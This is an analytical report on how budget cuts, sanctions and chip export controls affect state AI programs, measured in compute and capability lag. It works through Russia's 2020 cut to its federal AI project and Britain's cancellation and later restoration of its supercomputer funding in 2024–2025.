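# How Fiscal Shocks, Sanctions and Chip Controls Change National AI Programs

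## What a national AI program depends on, and what a shock can hit

A state AI program is the set of plans, budgets, computing facilities and state-backed firms through which a government tries to build national AI capability. It is narrower than the country's AI sector, most of which is usually private. Such programs have spread well beyond rich countries. Emerging economies adopted more than half of the new national AI strategies of 2024, according to the *AI Index Report 2026*, the yearly survey from Stanford University's AI institute (HAI). Most of these governments rely on inputs they neither make nor control, and a recession, a war or a US government decision can cut off one of them within days. The effect on the program depends on which input is lost and whether it can be replaced.

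### The inputs, and who supplies them

*AI Sovereignty* (2026) presents a qualitative model of how states gain power through AI. Its inputs include AI chips, electricity, water, skilled workers, datasets and the investment that pays for them. They also include algorithms and open-weight models, which are AI models whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and adapt.

National AI programs get money from governments and private investors, and in the United States the private share is far larger. Stanford HAI counts about $20.4 billion of public contracts and grants for AI from 2013 to 2024, against $285.9 billion of private investment in 2025 alone. The balance in China is different and harder to measure. American private investment was 23 times China's, but Stanford HAI also reports that Chinese government guidance funds (vehicles for investing state money in favored industries) put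 an estimated $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023. The same budget cut could therefore have little effect in one country and be serious in another.

A few American firms design most AI chips. Nvidia's chips account for over 60 percent of the world's AI computing power, and Google's and Amazon's make up much of the rest, based on figures in *Estimating the costs of AI chip production* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI. Designing chips is a separate business from making them. Google's partner Broadcom, for instance, places its manufacturing orders with TSMC, the Taiwanese contract chipmaker. An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory beside the processor that feed it data. A country that imports chips therefore depends on a chain of foreign firms, and according to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*, you can't tell from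 a count of finished chips which part of that chain has the tightest supply.

States own little of this hardware. Five American technology companies held an estimated 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Nvidia uses the term "sovereign AI" for projects supported by governments outside the United States, which made up around 15 percent of its AI sales in 2025. Even in these projects, Epoch AI finds, companies seem to own most of the chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent the great majority of their computing power from cloud companies. A government or a national champion can also rent, but it then depends on a provider that may have to obey another country's laws.

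Electricity mostly comes from the national grid, which gives governments more control over it than over chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimates that the world's AI chips, as counted early in 2026, would draw over 10 gigawatts, about twice the average consumption of New York City. The servers and buildings around them roughly double that. *Navigating the AI-Energy Nexus with Geopolitical Insight* (2025) explains that how much electricity limits AI programs varies with a country's climate, its environmental commitments and the kind of AI industry it wants.

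Skilled people come from universities and from abroad, and they can choose to leave. Stanford HAI finds that the United States still attracts more top AI specialists than any other country, though its lead is shrinking, and that cross-border movement in general has slowed. This slowdown probably makes it harder to replace a lost team by hiring.

Algorithms are the easiest input to obtain because researchers publish so many of them. Developers of open-weight models also publish the trained model itself. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters. One late stage of its training alone used about 10,500 Nvidia GB300 chips for four weeks. Anyone who downloads Beam benefits from that training without owning the chips used for it. They still need chips to run the model and more chips to adapt it, and they depend on developers abroad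 continuing to publish.

### Three ways to lose an input

A fiscal shock is a sudden loss of public money for a program, through a budget cut, a fall in revenue or a canceled commitment. Sellers will still ship chips and banks will still move payments, so if a private investor or the next government provides the money, the program can make its planned purchases later.

Sanctions are restrictions on trade, finance and other dealings that states impose on another country or its firms to punish or weaken that country. *Sanctions Primer* (Collins-Chase, 2023), a guide for the US Congress, lists measures such as freezing property, shutting people and firms out of the American financial system, and prohibiting most exports. Sanctions can also block payments. In 2022 SWIFT, the network through which more than 11,000 financial institutions send one another payment instructions, removed seven Russian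 institutions at the direction of the European Union (Congressional Research Service, 2022). A Russian buyer with money then needed both a seller willing to ship and a way to pay. Western governments also froze part of the Russian central bank's reserves, which shows that sanctions can cause a fiscal shock.

Export controls forbid the sale of particular goods to particular buyers, or require a license for it. For AI, the goods are chips and the machines that make them. A buyer may be rich and free to trade in almost everything else, yet unable to buy the controlled item legally at any price. The United States has been tightening its controls on advanced chips for China since 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*. The rules of October 2022 and October 2023 restricted advanced processors, and a later round added high-bandwidth memory (HBM),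 according to *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* from CSIS, a Washington think tank.

Analysts disagree about whether export controls are a kind of sanction. Collins-Chase counts them as one, but separating them is more useful when asking what a program can do next. A program hit by a fiscal shock needs another source of money. A program under sanctions needs a friendly third country that will sell to it and accept its payment. A program facing an export control needs to find a substitute for one item, smuggle it or rent it, and having plenty of money helps with each of these options.

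### Counting compute

Compute is the computing power available for training and running AI models. Because chips differ so much, analysts convert them into a common unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e). One H100e is the rated output of one Nvidia H100, a chip first shipped in 2022. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H100 SXM* lists the H100's peak as 1,979 trillion such operations per second.

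Suppose a government announces a facility with 30,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) treats about 1.5 of these as equal to one H100, so the facility has a rated output of 20,000 H100e, which is the figure that can be compared with other countries'. It would need about 25 to 30 megawatts. Huawei's 2025 sales are harder to convert because they mixed an older chip worth about a third of an H100 with a newer one worth about three quarters. A total of 800,000 chips means little without knowing how many of each were sold.

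Rated output comes from a specification sheet, and useful output is lower because processors wait for data, for one another and for repairs. Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, reviewed a group of Nvidia's own large clusters and found that training jobs achieved about 20 percent of rated output over two weeks. Engineers consider 35 to 50 percent healthy. At 20 percent, the imaginary facility does the work of 4,000 H100s at full rated output, and at 40 percent it does the work of 8,000. A program at 20 percent that lost half its chips could therefore, in principle, make up the whole loss with better engineering. It could do so only once, since nobody gets far past 50 percent. Outsiders can rarely check these figures, and even operators can be wrong. Pedersen and colleagues found one job with a reported figure of 54 percent that was achieving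 26 percent when they measured it on the hardware.

The H100e measure has other limits. Nvidia's H200 differs from the H100 mainly in having 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80, which helps when memory is the bottleneck but adds almost nothing to the H100e count. Chips can also arrive weeks or months before a data center switches them on. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) warns against treating a national supercomputer as equivalent to a private training cluster. Scientists may use much of a public machine's time for simulations unrelated to AI.

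### Level effects, growth effects and capability lag

A level effect is a one-time loss that leaves later growth unchanged, while a growth effect slows growth, so the gap keeps widening. Suppose a country has 100,000 H100e and its compute would have tripled every year, slightly below the 3.3-fold yearly growth that Epoch AI estimates for the world since 2022. With a level effect, it loses half its chips at the start and then continues tripling. With a growth effect, it loses nothing at the start, but its compute only doubles each year.

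| Years after the shock | No shock (H100e) | Half lost once, then tripling | Nothing lost, then doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 | 300,000 | 150,000 | 200,000 |
| 2 | 900,000 | 450,000 | 400,000 |
| 3 | 2,700,000 | 1,350,000 | 800,000 |

The one-time loss puts the country about seven and a half months behind its old path for as long as growth stays the same. The slower growth puts it about four months behind after one year, nine after two and thirteen after three. A comparison after only one year would make the slower growth look less harmful. This mistake is easy to make because several of the real shocks are only a year or two old.

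Governments ultimately care about what their models can do. Capability lag is the time between a leading model reaching a level of performance and a given country's best model reaching it. If the leader passes a test in January and the country's best model passes it in August, the lag is seven months. News reports more often give a gap in scores. Quartz, summarizing Stanford's index, wrote that in March 2026 Anthropic's top model was 2.7 percentage points ahead of the best Chinese one. A gap that size might be a few weeks of progress or most of a year, depending on how fast scores are rising and how close they are to the test's maximum.

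A lag in compute need not become an equal lag in capability. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) study the length of task, in human working time, that AI agents can complete. They derive that this length must grow in proportion to the growth of compute, so any lasting slowdown in compute growth would also slow the growth of capability. Under OpenAI's own projection of its compute, agents that complete month-long tasks with 80 percent reliability arrive seven years later than simple extrapolation suggests. In their model, better algorithms also come from spending on compute. But a country behind the frontier can import algorithms and download models, so its capability may well slip less than its stock of chips.

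### What can happen after a shock

In a durable slowdown, the program keeps growing more slowly than it would have without the shock, so it falls further behind the path it was on. Designers of sanctions and export controls generally hope for this growth effect.

A delay followed by recovery looks just as bad at first. Then the canceled machine gets built, or new chips arrive by another route, and growth returns to at least its old rate. As the table shows, returning to the old rate does not make up the lost months. To catch up, the program has to grow faster than before for a while.

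Redirection means that the program continues with other suppliers or other aims. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* judges that export controls made limited progress in constraining Chinese AI and clearly sped up Beijing's drive to make its own chips. Russia could turn to China, India, Turkey and Brazil, which never imposed sanctions on it, as sceptics note in the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Sanctions on Russia*. Redirection may overlap with a slowdown, since the substitute is often worse or more expensive.

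The remaining possibility is that the shock has no visible effect, and the program seems to develop as one would have expected without it. This is a weaker claim than saying the shock had no effect, especially where the data are poor.

### Why cause is hard to establish

Data on national AI programs are often poor because governments announce strategies and budgets but report what they actually spend late or never. Stanford HAI treats published strategies only as evidence of intent, and warns that its European spending figures often record the maximum value of a contract because actual payments are not available. A government may cut announced funding that it was never going to spend, or keep a budget on paper after the program has stalled.

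Where private companies own most of the chips and employ most of the researchers, a country's models can improve even if its state program collapses, or get worse while the state spends more than ever. A change in national capability after a fiscal shock is therefore weak evidence of the shock's effect unless public money made up a large share of total AI funding.

Shocks also arrive together, and nobody can observe the path a country would have taken without them. *Russia Sanctions and Export Controls* (2025), from the GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, estimates that path for the Russian economy as a whole. It uses a synthetic control, a method that blends other countries into a stand-in whose economy tracked Russia's before 2022 and then compares the two afterwards. Russian growth in 2022 was about 6 percentage points lower than it might have been, while growth in 2023 and 2024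 was not statistically different from what the stand-in implied. That is roughly a level effect. But the estimate covers everything that hit Russia from 2022 on, including the invasion, so it cannot isolate the effect of sanctions. The American measures also came together, with the Treasury sanctioning Russia's two largest banks and the Commerce Department imposing export controls on February 24 and 25, 2022.

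Building a stand-in for an AI program is even harder because there are few programs to blend. Stanford HAI counted three large state-backed AI supercomputers in the Middle East and North Africa in 2025, so canceling one would have cut the regional total by a third. A forecaster also can't assume that conditions would have stayed the same without the shock. The compute behind the most notable AI models has grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). If a program kept all its chips through a shock but added none for a year, its compute would have fallen by about three quarters relative to those models.

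## Russia's AI budget cut in the 2020 pandemic

In August 2020, the Russian government cut planned federal funding for its national AI project from about 90 billion rubles to less than 30 billion. Russian organizations could still buy American and Taiwanese chips at the time, so the case is close to a pure fiscal shock, at least until Russia invaded Ukraine eighteen months later.

### The 2019 strategy and its two funding plans

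President Vladimir Putin approved a national AI strategy in October 2019. One of its goals was to raise Russia's share of the world AI market from 0.2 percent in 2018 to 1.8 percent in 2024. *Russia’s Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (Petrella, Miller and Cooper, 2021) found the strategy vague and short of information about funding. The decree that enacted it (President of Russia, *Национальная стратегия развития искусственного интеллекта на период до 2030 года*) gave the government until December 15, 2019 to approve a federal AI project and required it to provide money for AI in the budgets it would draft from 2020 to 2030.

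Russia then had two AI funding plans, both drafted by Sberbank, the country's largest bank, which is state-owned. The first, the AI Roadmap, was one of a series of plans for new digital technologies. In October 2019, its planned investment through 2024 was 392 billion rubles, of which only 56.8 billion would come from the state. By February 2020 the total had fallen to 244 billion, though the federal share had risen to 91 billion. The second plan, the federal AI project that Putin had ordered, had a separate budget. Sberbank's first draft of the project requested about 90 billion rubles of federal money. It is unclear whether this sum overlapped with the roadmap's 91 billion, so the two cannot safely be added together.

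### From 125 billion rubles to 36 billion

The pandemic cut reduced the federal AI project's planned budget from 125 billion rubles at the start of the year to 27.7 billion. Kommersant's *Искусственно раздутый интеллект* (2020) ("Artificially Inflated Intelligence") first reported the cut on August 17, based on a letter that a deputy communications minister had sent to other ministries four days earlier.

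The decision was probably made before the letter. On July 3, Russian media were still reporting a federal contribution of over 89 billion rubles, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Russia*, a newsletter from the American research organization CNA. That same day, First Deputy Prime Minister Andrei Belousov held a meeting at which the communications ministry was told to find about 25 billion rubles for AI through 2024, according to minutes later seen by Kommersant.

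A government commission approved the project on August 27. The project's "passport", the document that fixes a Russian federal project's targets and funding, lists yet another total, 36.3 billion rubles (Russian Government Commission on Digital Development, *Паспорт федерального проекта "Искусственный интеллект" национальной программы "Цифровая экономика Российской Федерации"*, 2020).

| Stage | Period | Federal money (billion rubles) | Other money | Total |
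|---|---|---|---|---|
| First draft, December 2019 | to 2024 | 90.5 | 29.5 | 120 |
| Plan in early 2020 | to 2024 | 89.7 | 35.3 | 125 |
| Ministry letter, August 13, 2020 | to 2024 | 22.4 | 5.3 | 27.7 |
| Approved passport, August 27, 2020 | 2021–2024 | 29.4 | 6.9 | 36.3 |
| Draft federal budget, September 2020 | 2021–2023 | 16.5 | not included | 16.5 |

The increase from 22.4 to 29.4 billion rubles between the August figures was almost entirely for hardware, paid for by another program. According to ICT.Moscow's *"Artificial Intelligence" federal project was approved* (2020), 22.5 billion rubles came from the Digital Economy program and 6.91 billion from a separate state program for the electronics industry. The three hardware items in the passport also total exactly 6.91 billion. Funding from the Digital Economy program, the project's main source of money, therefore hardly changed.

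The same arithmetic explains the 16.5 billion rubles in the September draft budget, which Petrella and colleagues took for a further cut. Without the hardware items and the year 2024, the August passport comes to 16.6 billion rubles. The yearly amounts match too. ICT.Moscow's *Almost $218 million will be spent on the federal project "Artificial Intelligence"* (2020) lists $54 million for 2021, $86 million for 2022 and $78 million for 2023, and the passport without hardware gives nearly the same sums at that month's exchange rate. So there was probably only one cut in 2020, which newspapers reported in different ways. CNA dated the final approval to early December but gave the August totals.

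The cut was 75 percent if measured from 89.7 billion rubles to 22.4 billion, or 67 percent if measured from 89.7 billion to 29.4 billion. The 67 percent figure is the right one if the early plan also included hardware, which is unclear. The early plan had also assigned 4.9 billion rubles to 2020, but the approved project did not start until January 2021.

### Why AI lost more than other spending

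The pandemic and a crash in oil prices had left Russia with an expected deficit of around 5 percent of GDP. In July 2020, the Finance Ministry proposed cutting unprotected parts of the budget by up to 10 percent and defense by 5 percent, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Signals Return to Fiscal Conservatism With Future Budget Cuts* (2020). The AI project's percentage cut was about seven times the 10 percent maximum.

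These percentages measure different things, though. The Finance Ministry was cutting a budget that already paid salaries and contractors. The AI project had no staff, grant holders or contracts, and its 89.7 billion rubles were a request, written by a bank that expected to gain from it. Reducing a request doesn't take money from anyone already receiving it, which probably explains most of the difference.

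The project had also missed its December 2019 deadline, before the pandemic reached Russia. A source close to the working group told Kommersant that the main obstacle was disagreement among ministries. If the government had approved the project on time, some of the money might have been in the 2020 budget and harder to remove, but it was still a draft when the state began looking for savings. The Digital Economy program, which was to pay for most of the project, also faced a proposed cut of 92 billion rubles over 2021–2023.

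Putin's support secured the project but did not prevent the cut to its budget. When he ordered the government in early July to "take final measures" to approve the project and its funding, Belousov's meeting had already set the lower figure. Nikolai Legkodimov of the consulting firm KPMG gave Kommersant a less flattering explanation for the cut. He thought that the Russian state's interest in new technologies comes in cycles, and that the pandemic might be turning its attention from AI to biotechnology.

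### A cut or a change of method

An anonymous source familiar with the budget process told Kommersant that the new figure reflected a change in the approach to budgeting, not a cut. The source said the 22.4 billion rubles were only a "central part" for development and ministries would pay for the rest from their own digitization budgets, so the total might even exceed the original plan. On the record, the communications ministry told the newspaper only that the budget was not yet final, though the anonymous source's account is sometimes taken for the official reply.

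A Sberbank presentation that Kommersant saw supports both readings. It attributed part of the reduction to merging some measures and moving others to different budgets. It also said the budget squeeze had reduced funding for every measure.

The passport lists many AI uses that ministries and agencies were to introduce by 2024, including 5,000 driverless vehicles, precision farming on a quarter of fields, and 20 medical AI products used in over 60 percent of public medical institutions. But based on figures from CNA and the passport, the project's other items add up to nearly all of the 36.3 billion rubles. The project therefore left almost the entire cost of meeting these targets to other budgets, as the anonymous source had described.

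It is more doubtful that the other budgets had the money. ICT.Moscow reported that the health ministry, the agriculture ministry and the agricultural inspectorate all refused to endorse the project because it contained no funding for their part of the work. They would have had little reason to refuse if they already had the money. The unfunded work included AI in medical facilities, crop forecasts and satellite image analysis to detect misuse of land. These aims stayed in the document, so the government never formally dropped them. Without figures for what each ministry later spent on AI, it is impossible to tell how much of the missing 67 billion rubles their budgets replaced.

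### What the remaining money bought

Four items made up 84 percent of the approved plan. The largest was 10.3 billion rubles for at least 50 pilot projects in industry, run by the Skolkovo Foundation, a state-backed innovation fund, with companies paying about half. Another 7.3 billion would support six university and institute research centers, and 7.1 billion would fund grants to small firms and open-source developers. The fourth was 6 billion for "niche" AI hardware, with a target of three finished products by 2024. Most of the rest was for training, hackathons, technical standards and a publicity campaign to increase trust in AI.

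The plan did not include a large machine for training AI models. Besides the niche products, its hardware section covered market research and a shared center where chip designers could test their work. The approved project would therefore have added little to Russia's compute even if it had been fully funded on time, and a larger budget divided the same way would not have added much either.

Records of payments are patchy, but firms did receive grants. In 2021 the fund that supports small firms offered 140 grants, received more than 170 applications, judged this too few and reopened the call, according to Realnoe Vremya's *Vyacheslav Fedulov*, a report on a briefing by the deputy economy minister of that name. For these grants, a shortage of good applicants may have mattered as much as a shortage of money. From January to November 2022 almost 300 AI start-ups received more than 1.6 billion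 rubles, according to AK&M's *For 11 months, 300 AI startups received state support* (2022). The passport's budget for small-firm grants that year was 1.9 billion rubles, so the reduced program seems to have been roughly on schedule even in the first year of the war.

It also beat some of its targets. *В 2023 году публикации по теме «Искусственный интеллект» превысили плановые значения*, from the Russian Ministry of Science and Higher Education, reports 137 AI articles in leading journals in 2023 by one database and 77 by another, against a target of 60. Russia's h-index in AI (the largest number h such that h of its papers have at least h citations each) was 76 or 84, against a target of 53. These results are weak evidence that the reduced budget was enough. The passport gave this part of the research program no money of its own, and Russia probably set the citation target too low, since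 it beat it by about half. Citations also reflect papers written years earlier.

A week after the cut became public, the trade magazine CRN asked several established AI companies which projects they would freeze, and found no large company that expected direct harm. KORUS Consulting republished the article as *Пострадает ли канал продаж от секвестра федерального проекта «Искусственный интеллект»?* (2020). The software firms ABBYY and Naumen both replied that their AI work did not depend on the federal project. ABBYY's representative added that the state should keep supporting demand, education and access to data. A manager at KORUS thought that only the government agencies would suffer. CRN did not ask the start-ups that would have applied for grants.

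### Sberbank's own spending

Russia had put a bank, Sberbank, in charge of much of its AI policy. Petrella and colleagues attribute this partly to the bank's record with technology and partly to politics. The Kremlin distrusted Yandex, the country's largest technology company, and the state defense conglomerate Rostec did not compete to draft the AI Roadmap. Sberbank was loyal, and its chief executive, German Gref, was a former economy minister. Some officials may also have preferred a bank because it would keep AI investment away from the military and security services.

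In February 2020 Sberbank offered to provide 112 billion of the Roadmap's 244 billion rubles, more than the federal budget would. Almost 55 billion of this was for AI in the bank's own business. Petrella and colleagues judge that Sberbank would probably have made such investments anyway, so counting them as part of a national plan made the plan look larger than it was. For the same reason, a budget cut could not remove them. In September 2020, a month after the government approved the smaller project, Sberbank presented a family of AI voice assistants and dropped the word "bank" from its logo.

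Gref told Putin in July 2023 that the bank invested about $1 billion a year in AI and got about $3 billion back, according to Interfax's *Investments in Artificial Intelligence provide threefold payback*. Two months later, Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin announced 5.2 billion rubles of federal AI money for 2024, which Sputnik's *Russia to invest 54mln in development of AI technologies in 2024* (2023) converted to $54 million. On these figures, the state-owned bank was spending about eighteen times as much on AI each year as the federal government planned to spend in 2024.

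Gref's figure is a round number from an executive with a reason to impress, and much of the money goes into banking. Sberbank's first deputy chairman said in Interfax's *Sberbank plans to generate earnings of around 450 bln rubles in 2024* that the bank uses AI in every decision on loans to individuals, but better loan decisions do little for national AI capability. Even if only a tenth of the billion dollars went to general AI research and computing, that would be nearly twice the federal allocation. A forecaster who watched only the state budget in 2020 would have missed most of the relevant spending.

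Sberbank was an imperfect substitute for federal money because it pays for what is useful to itself. It had no obvious reason to fund crop forecasts for the agriculture ministry or doctoral students at regional universities. Losing the federal money probably made Russian AI more dependent on a few large firms, even if total spending hardly fell.

### The 2023 revision and the budgets to 2026

The government replaced the AI Roadmap at the end of December 2022. According to Russian Life's *No Money, No AI* (2023), state funding fell from 56.8 billion rubles through 2024 to 24.6 billion through 2030, and money from other sources fell from 334 billion to 111 billion.

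The new plan also covers more years, so these totals understate the fall. If the old plan covered five years and the new one covers eight, state funding dropped from about 11 billion rubles a year to 3 billion, and other funding from 67 billion a year to 14 billion. On these figures, total yearly funding fell by a factor of between four and five, though bne IntelliNews' *Russia to slash AI development support* described a cut of more than tenfold. The tenfold figure seems to come from the Roadmap's forecast of the Russian AI market, which shrank to less than a tenth of the 160 billion rubles once expected by 2024.

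Sberbank was to provide about 100 billion rubles of the new outside money over eight years. At the exchange rate Sputnik used, this roughly equals one year of the spending Gref reported. The Roadmap evidently counts only a small part of the bank's AI spending, so a smaller commitment in the document does not necessarily mean that the bank invested less.

The federal project ran until 2024, as planned. Mishustin announced 5.2 billion rubles for that year, 31 percent less than the 7.5 billion in the project's passport, or 12 percent less if his figure left out hardware. A new AI project then began within a national project called Data Economy. A chart in *Бюджет для граждан* ("Budget for Citizens"), a guide to the 2025–2027 federal budget, appears to show 7.7 billion rubles for the new project in 2025, 10 billion in 2026 and 8.8 billion in 2027.

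The 2026 figure is uncertain. The Russian Ministry of Finance's *Бюджет для граждан 2026–2028* (2025) shows that the government's September 2025 draft budget allotted 155.3 billion rubles to the whole Data Economy project for 2026, about 4 percent less than planned a year earlier. If AI kept its share, it would get about 9.6 billion, or 0.02 percent of federal spending. The government amended the draft in November, and www1.ru's *Минфин внёс поправки в проект федерального бюджета на 2026 год* (2025) lists 44.6 billion rubles for Data Economy among the changes. That sum is weak evidence of AI funding because the project also pays for internet access, cybersecurity and online public services.

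Regions have begun to add their own money, which the 2020 project did not include. Tatarstan plans to spend 5 billion rubles on AI from 2026 to 2030, according to Ilya Nachvin of Realnoe Vremya.

### Separating the cut from the war

Federal funding never returned to the path planned before the pandemic. The early plan allotted 4.9 billion rubles for 2020 and an average of about 21 billion a year from 2021 to 2024. The approved project averaged 7.4 billion a year, and even the 10 billion foreseen for 2026 is less than half the old average. Inflation widens the gap, since Russian prices rose by 9.5 percent in 2024 alone. The cut appears to have kept funding at a lower level for at least six years.

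The later part of this gap is much harder to attribute to the pandemic. The reduced project ran for less than fourteen months before the invasion of February 2022, and much of its first year went to writing rules and choosing grant winners. After that, the war put new demands on the budget, sanctions cut off chips, and many specialists left. The Roadmap revision suggests what might have happened to a larger AI project. In December 2022 the government cut the Roadmap's yearly state funding by about 73 percent, close to the cut it had made to the federal project in 2020. The economy ministry told Kommersant that it had reworked the document after sanctions to focus on AI products that Russia needed to develop itself. Some of that reduction may have been a delayed effect of the pandemic, since Petrella and colleagues had expected the Roadmap to suffer too. But even if the 90 billion rubles had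 survived 2020, the war could easily have led the government to cut much of what remained.

Only the losses from before the invasion can therefore be clearly attributed to the pandemic. If the early plan had spread its money evenly over 2021–2024, the project lost about 15 billion rubles in 2021, in addition to the 4.9 billion for 2020, for a total of around $260 million. That is more than the $172.5 million that Russian companies invested in AI in 2019, by the market research firm IDC's estimate, but much less than the $1 billion a year that Gref later claimed for Sberbank alone. IDC and Gref were almost certainly using different definitions of AI investment.

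Market statistics also can't show whether the cut did harm. Mishustin put the Russian AI market at almost 650 billion rubles in 2022, up 18 percent in a year, while the forecast in the Roadmap approved that December was less than 16 billion. These two government figures differ about fortyfold, so the market data are too unreliable to detect a loss of this size.

Lasting damage is more likely in academic research. The *Artificial Intelligence Almanac* (2021), from the NTI Competence Center for Artificial Intelligence at MIPT, a leading Moscow technical university, described Russian AI as lagging at the end of 2020 and recommended three to five times more research funding. The federal project had just shrunk by about the same factor, although only part of its original budget was meant for research. Public-sector AI probably suffered too, since the ministries had said they lacked the money to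 introduce it. The 2020 cut had no visible effect on the country's most capable models, which Sberbank and Yandex built largely with their own resources, and the lost budget might have contributed little to them anyway.

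## Britain's canceled and restored AI supercomputers, 2024–2026

Britain canceled £1.3 billion of planned public computing in August 2024 and promised a larger sum ten months later, whereas Russia's AI project never got back the money it lost in 2020. Throughout this period, British buyers could import any AI chip they could pay for, so the shock affected only funding.

### What the government shelved

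In March 2023 the previous Conservative government promised £900 million for an "exascale" supercomputer and an AI Research Resource (Coveney and Highfield, 2024, *The UK can’t continue its shambolic stop-go approach to supercomputing*). An exascale machine performs a billion billion calculations a second, about 50 times as many as ARCHER2, the national supercomputer in use since 2021. The AI Research Resource (AIRR) is a group of public supercomputers for academics, companies and public bodies. In October 2023 the government chose Edinburgh to host the exascale machine, which was due to start work in 2025 (Data Center Dynamics, *University of Edinburgh's vice chancellor lobbies politicians to restore exascale supercomputer funding*).

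On August 2, 2024, the Labour government elected in July withdrew £800 million for Edinburgh and £500 million for expanding the AIRR, according to the BBC's *Government shelves £1.3bn UK tech and AI plans*. It kept another £300 million for the AIRR because that money had already been distributed, according to The Independent's *Government cuts £1.3bn of UK tech and AI funding*. The cut removed about 80 percent of the £1.6 billion promised.

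The surviving £300 million covered two machines. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a record of a minister's written answer, shows that in July 2024 Isambard-AI in Bristol was still under construction. Dawn, a smaller machine in Cambridge, was serving early users with about 400 Intel chips. Work on both continued. The exascale project had a new £31 million building, which the University of Edinburgh had paid for, but no supplier. In April 2024 the government was still sounding out possible suppliers, a stage it called "market engagement", according to Parallel Parliament's *ICT* (2024). As in Russia, funds that had not yet been paid out were the most exposed to cuts.

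### The dispute over whether the money existed

The Treasury's case began with the public finances. Chancellor Rachel Reeves, the finance minister, had claimed that week that the Conservatives left a £22 billion hole in them, according to Times Higher Education's *Edinburgh supercomputer cancellation science's HS2 moment*. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology said the computing projects were among billions of pounds of "unfunded commitments".

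Peter Kyle, the minister in charge of the department, defended the decision to the Lords Science and Technology Committee that November. He said that the Treasury had allocated none of the £1.3 billion and that nobody had produced a document showing otherwise (*Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology (non-inquiry session)*, 2024). The options were to take the money from the rest of the department's budget, keep talking about an unfunded project, or look for new money that did not exist. Kyle also wanted to plan for the country's needs in 2024, since many of the promises were by then years old.

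The Conservatives replied that they had fully funded the Edinburgh project, according to Holyrood's *Funding for Edinburgh's supercomputer never existed says technology secretary*. Their spokesman Andrew Griffith told the BBC that officials had expected the department to underspend that year. But one year's underspend would not pay for an £800 million machine that takes several years to build. Kyle's account also matches a September 2024 written answer in Parallel Parliament's *ICT* (2024), which states that the March 2023 Budget announced the project without allocating new funding.

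Kyle was probably right that the promise was unfunded, but canceling it may still have been unwise. *DSIT's investment in research infrastructure* (2026), a report by the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending auditor, attributes the cancellation to "short-term affordability challenges". The government could have chosen to fund the promise instead, and it did so within a year.

The critics' stronger objection was to the stopping and starting. Coveney and Highfield wanted a long-term plan that would survive changes of government, and the trade body techUK warned that Britain would lose out without quick new proposals. The project had already been slow under the Conservatives. Mark Parsons, director of Edinburgh's supercomputing center, showed the Foundation for Science and Technology a timeline that dates the first draft of a business case to 2019. The National Audit Office found that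 several reviews from 2020 onwards had recommended a large increase in computing capability. No government funded such an increase until 2025.

### The reversal

The October 2024 Budget changed the government's fiscal rules to allow more investment in infrastructure. In its January 2025 response to the *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, the government accepted a recommendation to expand public AI compute at least twentyfold by 2030. It also promised a new facility that would double the AIRR's capacity, with a site and suppliers in place that year.

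In June 2025, the UK government announced up to £750 million for a national supercomputer in Edinburgh (*Scotland to host UK’s national supercomputer as Chancellor confirms £750 million investment*), two days after the prime minister promised an extra £1 billion for AI compute. A month later, the government's *UK Compute Roadmap* combined these sums into a plan for up to £2 billion of public investment.

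Kyle switched on Isambard-AI on July 17, 2025, according to the University of Bristol's *UK’s most powerful supercomputer launches in Bristol* (2025). It has 5,448 Nvidia H100-generation chips, or roughly 5,400 H100e. The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026) puts public AI compute at 2 exaFLOPs (billion billion calculations a second) in 2024 and 21 in 2025, with a target of 420 for 2030. These figures count the fast, low-precision calculations that suit AI, whereas "exascale" at Edinburgh refers to the precise calculations that simulations need.

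The government's figures also look about twice as high as they would be under the H100e measure. Isambard-AI's chips total about 11 exaFLOPs at the H100's standard 8-bit rating. The official figure of 21 exaFLOPs is probably based on a doubled rating that Nvidia advertises for calculations in which the chip can skip zeros. If the 2030 target also uses the doubled rating, it equals about 110,000 H100e.

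The increase in 2025 came from projects the government had never canceled. By April 2026 the restored money had added no chips to Isambard-AI or Dawn. That June, in the Public Accounts Committee's *Investment in research infrastructure* (2026), Emran Mian, the department's top official, was still describing the kind of system the government wanted to buy with the AIRR money. It would accommodate several kinds of chip, including British designs.

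| Project | August 2024 | June 2025 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edinburgh machine | £800 million withdrawn | Up to £750 million promised | Building frame complete, supplier not yet chosen |
| AIRR expansion | £500 million withdrawn | About £1 billion promised | No chips added to Isambard-AI or Dawn by April |
| Isambard-AI and Dawn | £300 million kept | Isambard-AI about to open | Both running |

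The Malaysian broadcaster Awani's *UK peruntuk AS$1 bilion bangunkan superkomputer nasional dengan AI* (2026) describes a new £750 million for a national AI supercomputer, part of a hardware plan published in June 2026. This may not be additional money and could easily be counted twice. The amount equals Edinburgh's budget, but Mian connected the same plan to the AIRR's billion.

### How long the delay was

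The Edinburgh project went without a funding promise for ten months, but the machine will be delayed by longer than that. Bidding opened at the end of July 2026, according to EPCC (2026), the supercomputing center that Parsons directs. EPCC expects a winner in early 2027 and a service for researchers in the first quarter of 2028. EPCC's *AI Minister marks milestone on supercomputer build* (2026) reports that workers completed the building's steel frame in September. The National Audit Office gives December 2027 as the switch-on date, which it says is possible only because the university had already paid for a 30-megawatt grid connection.

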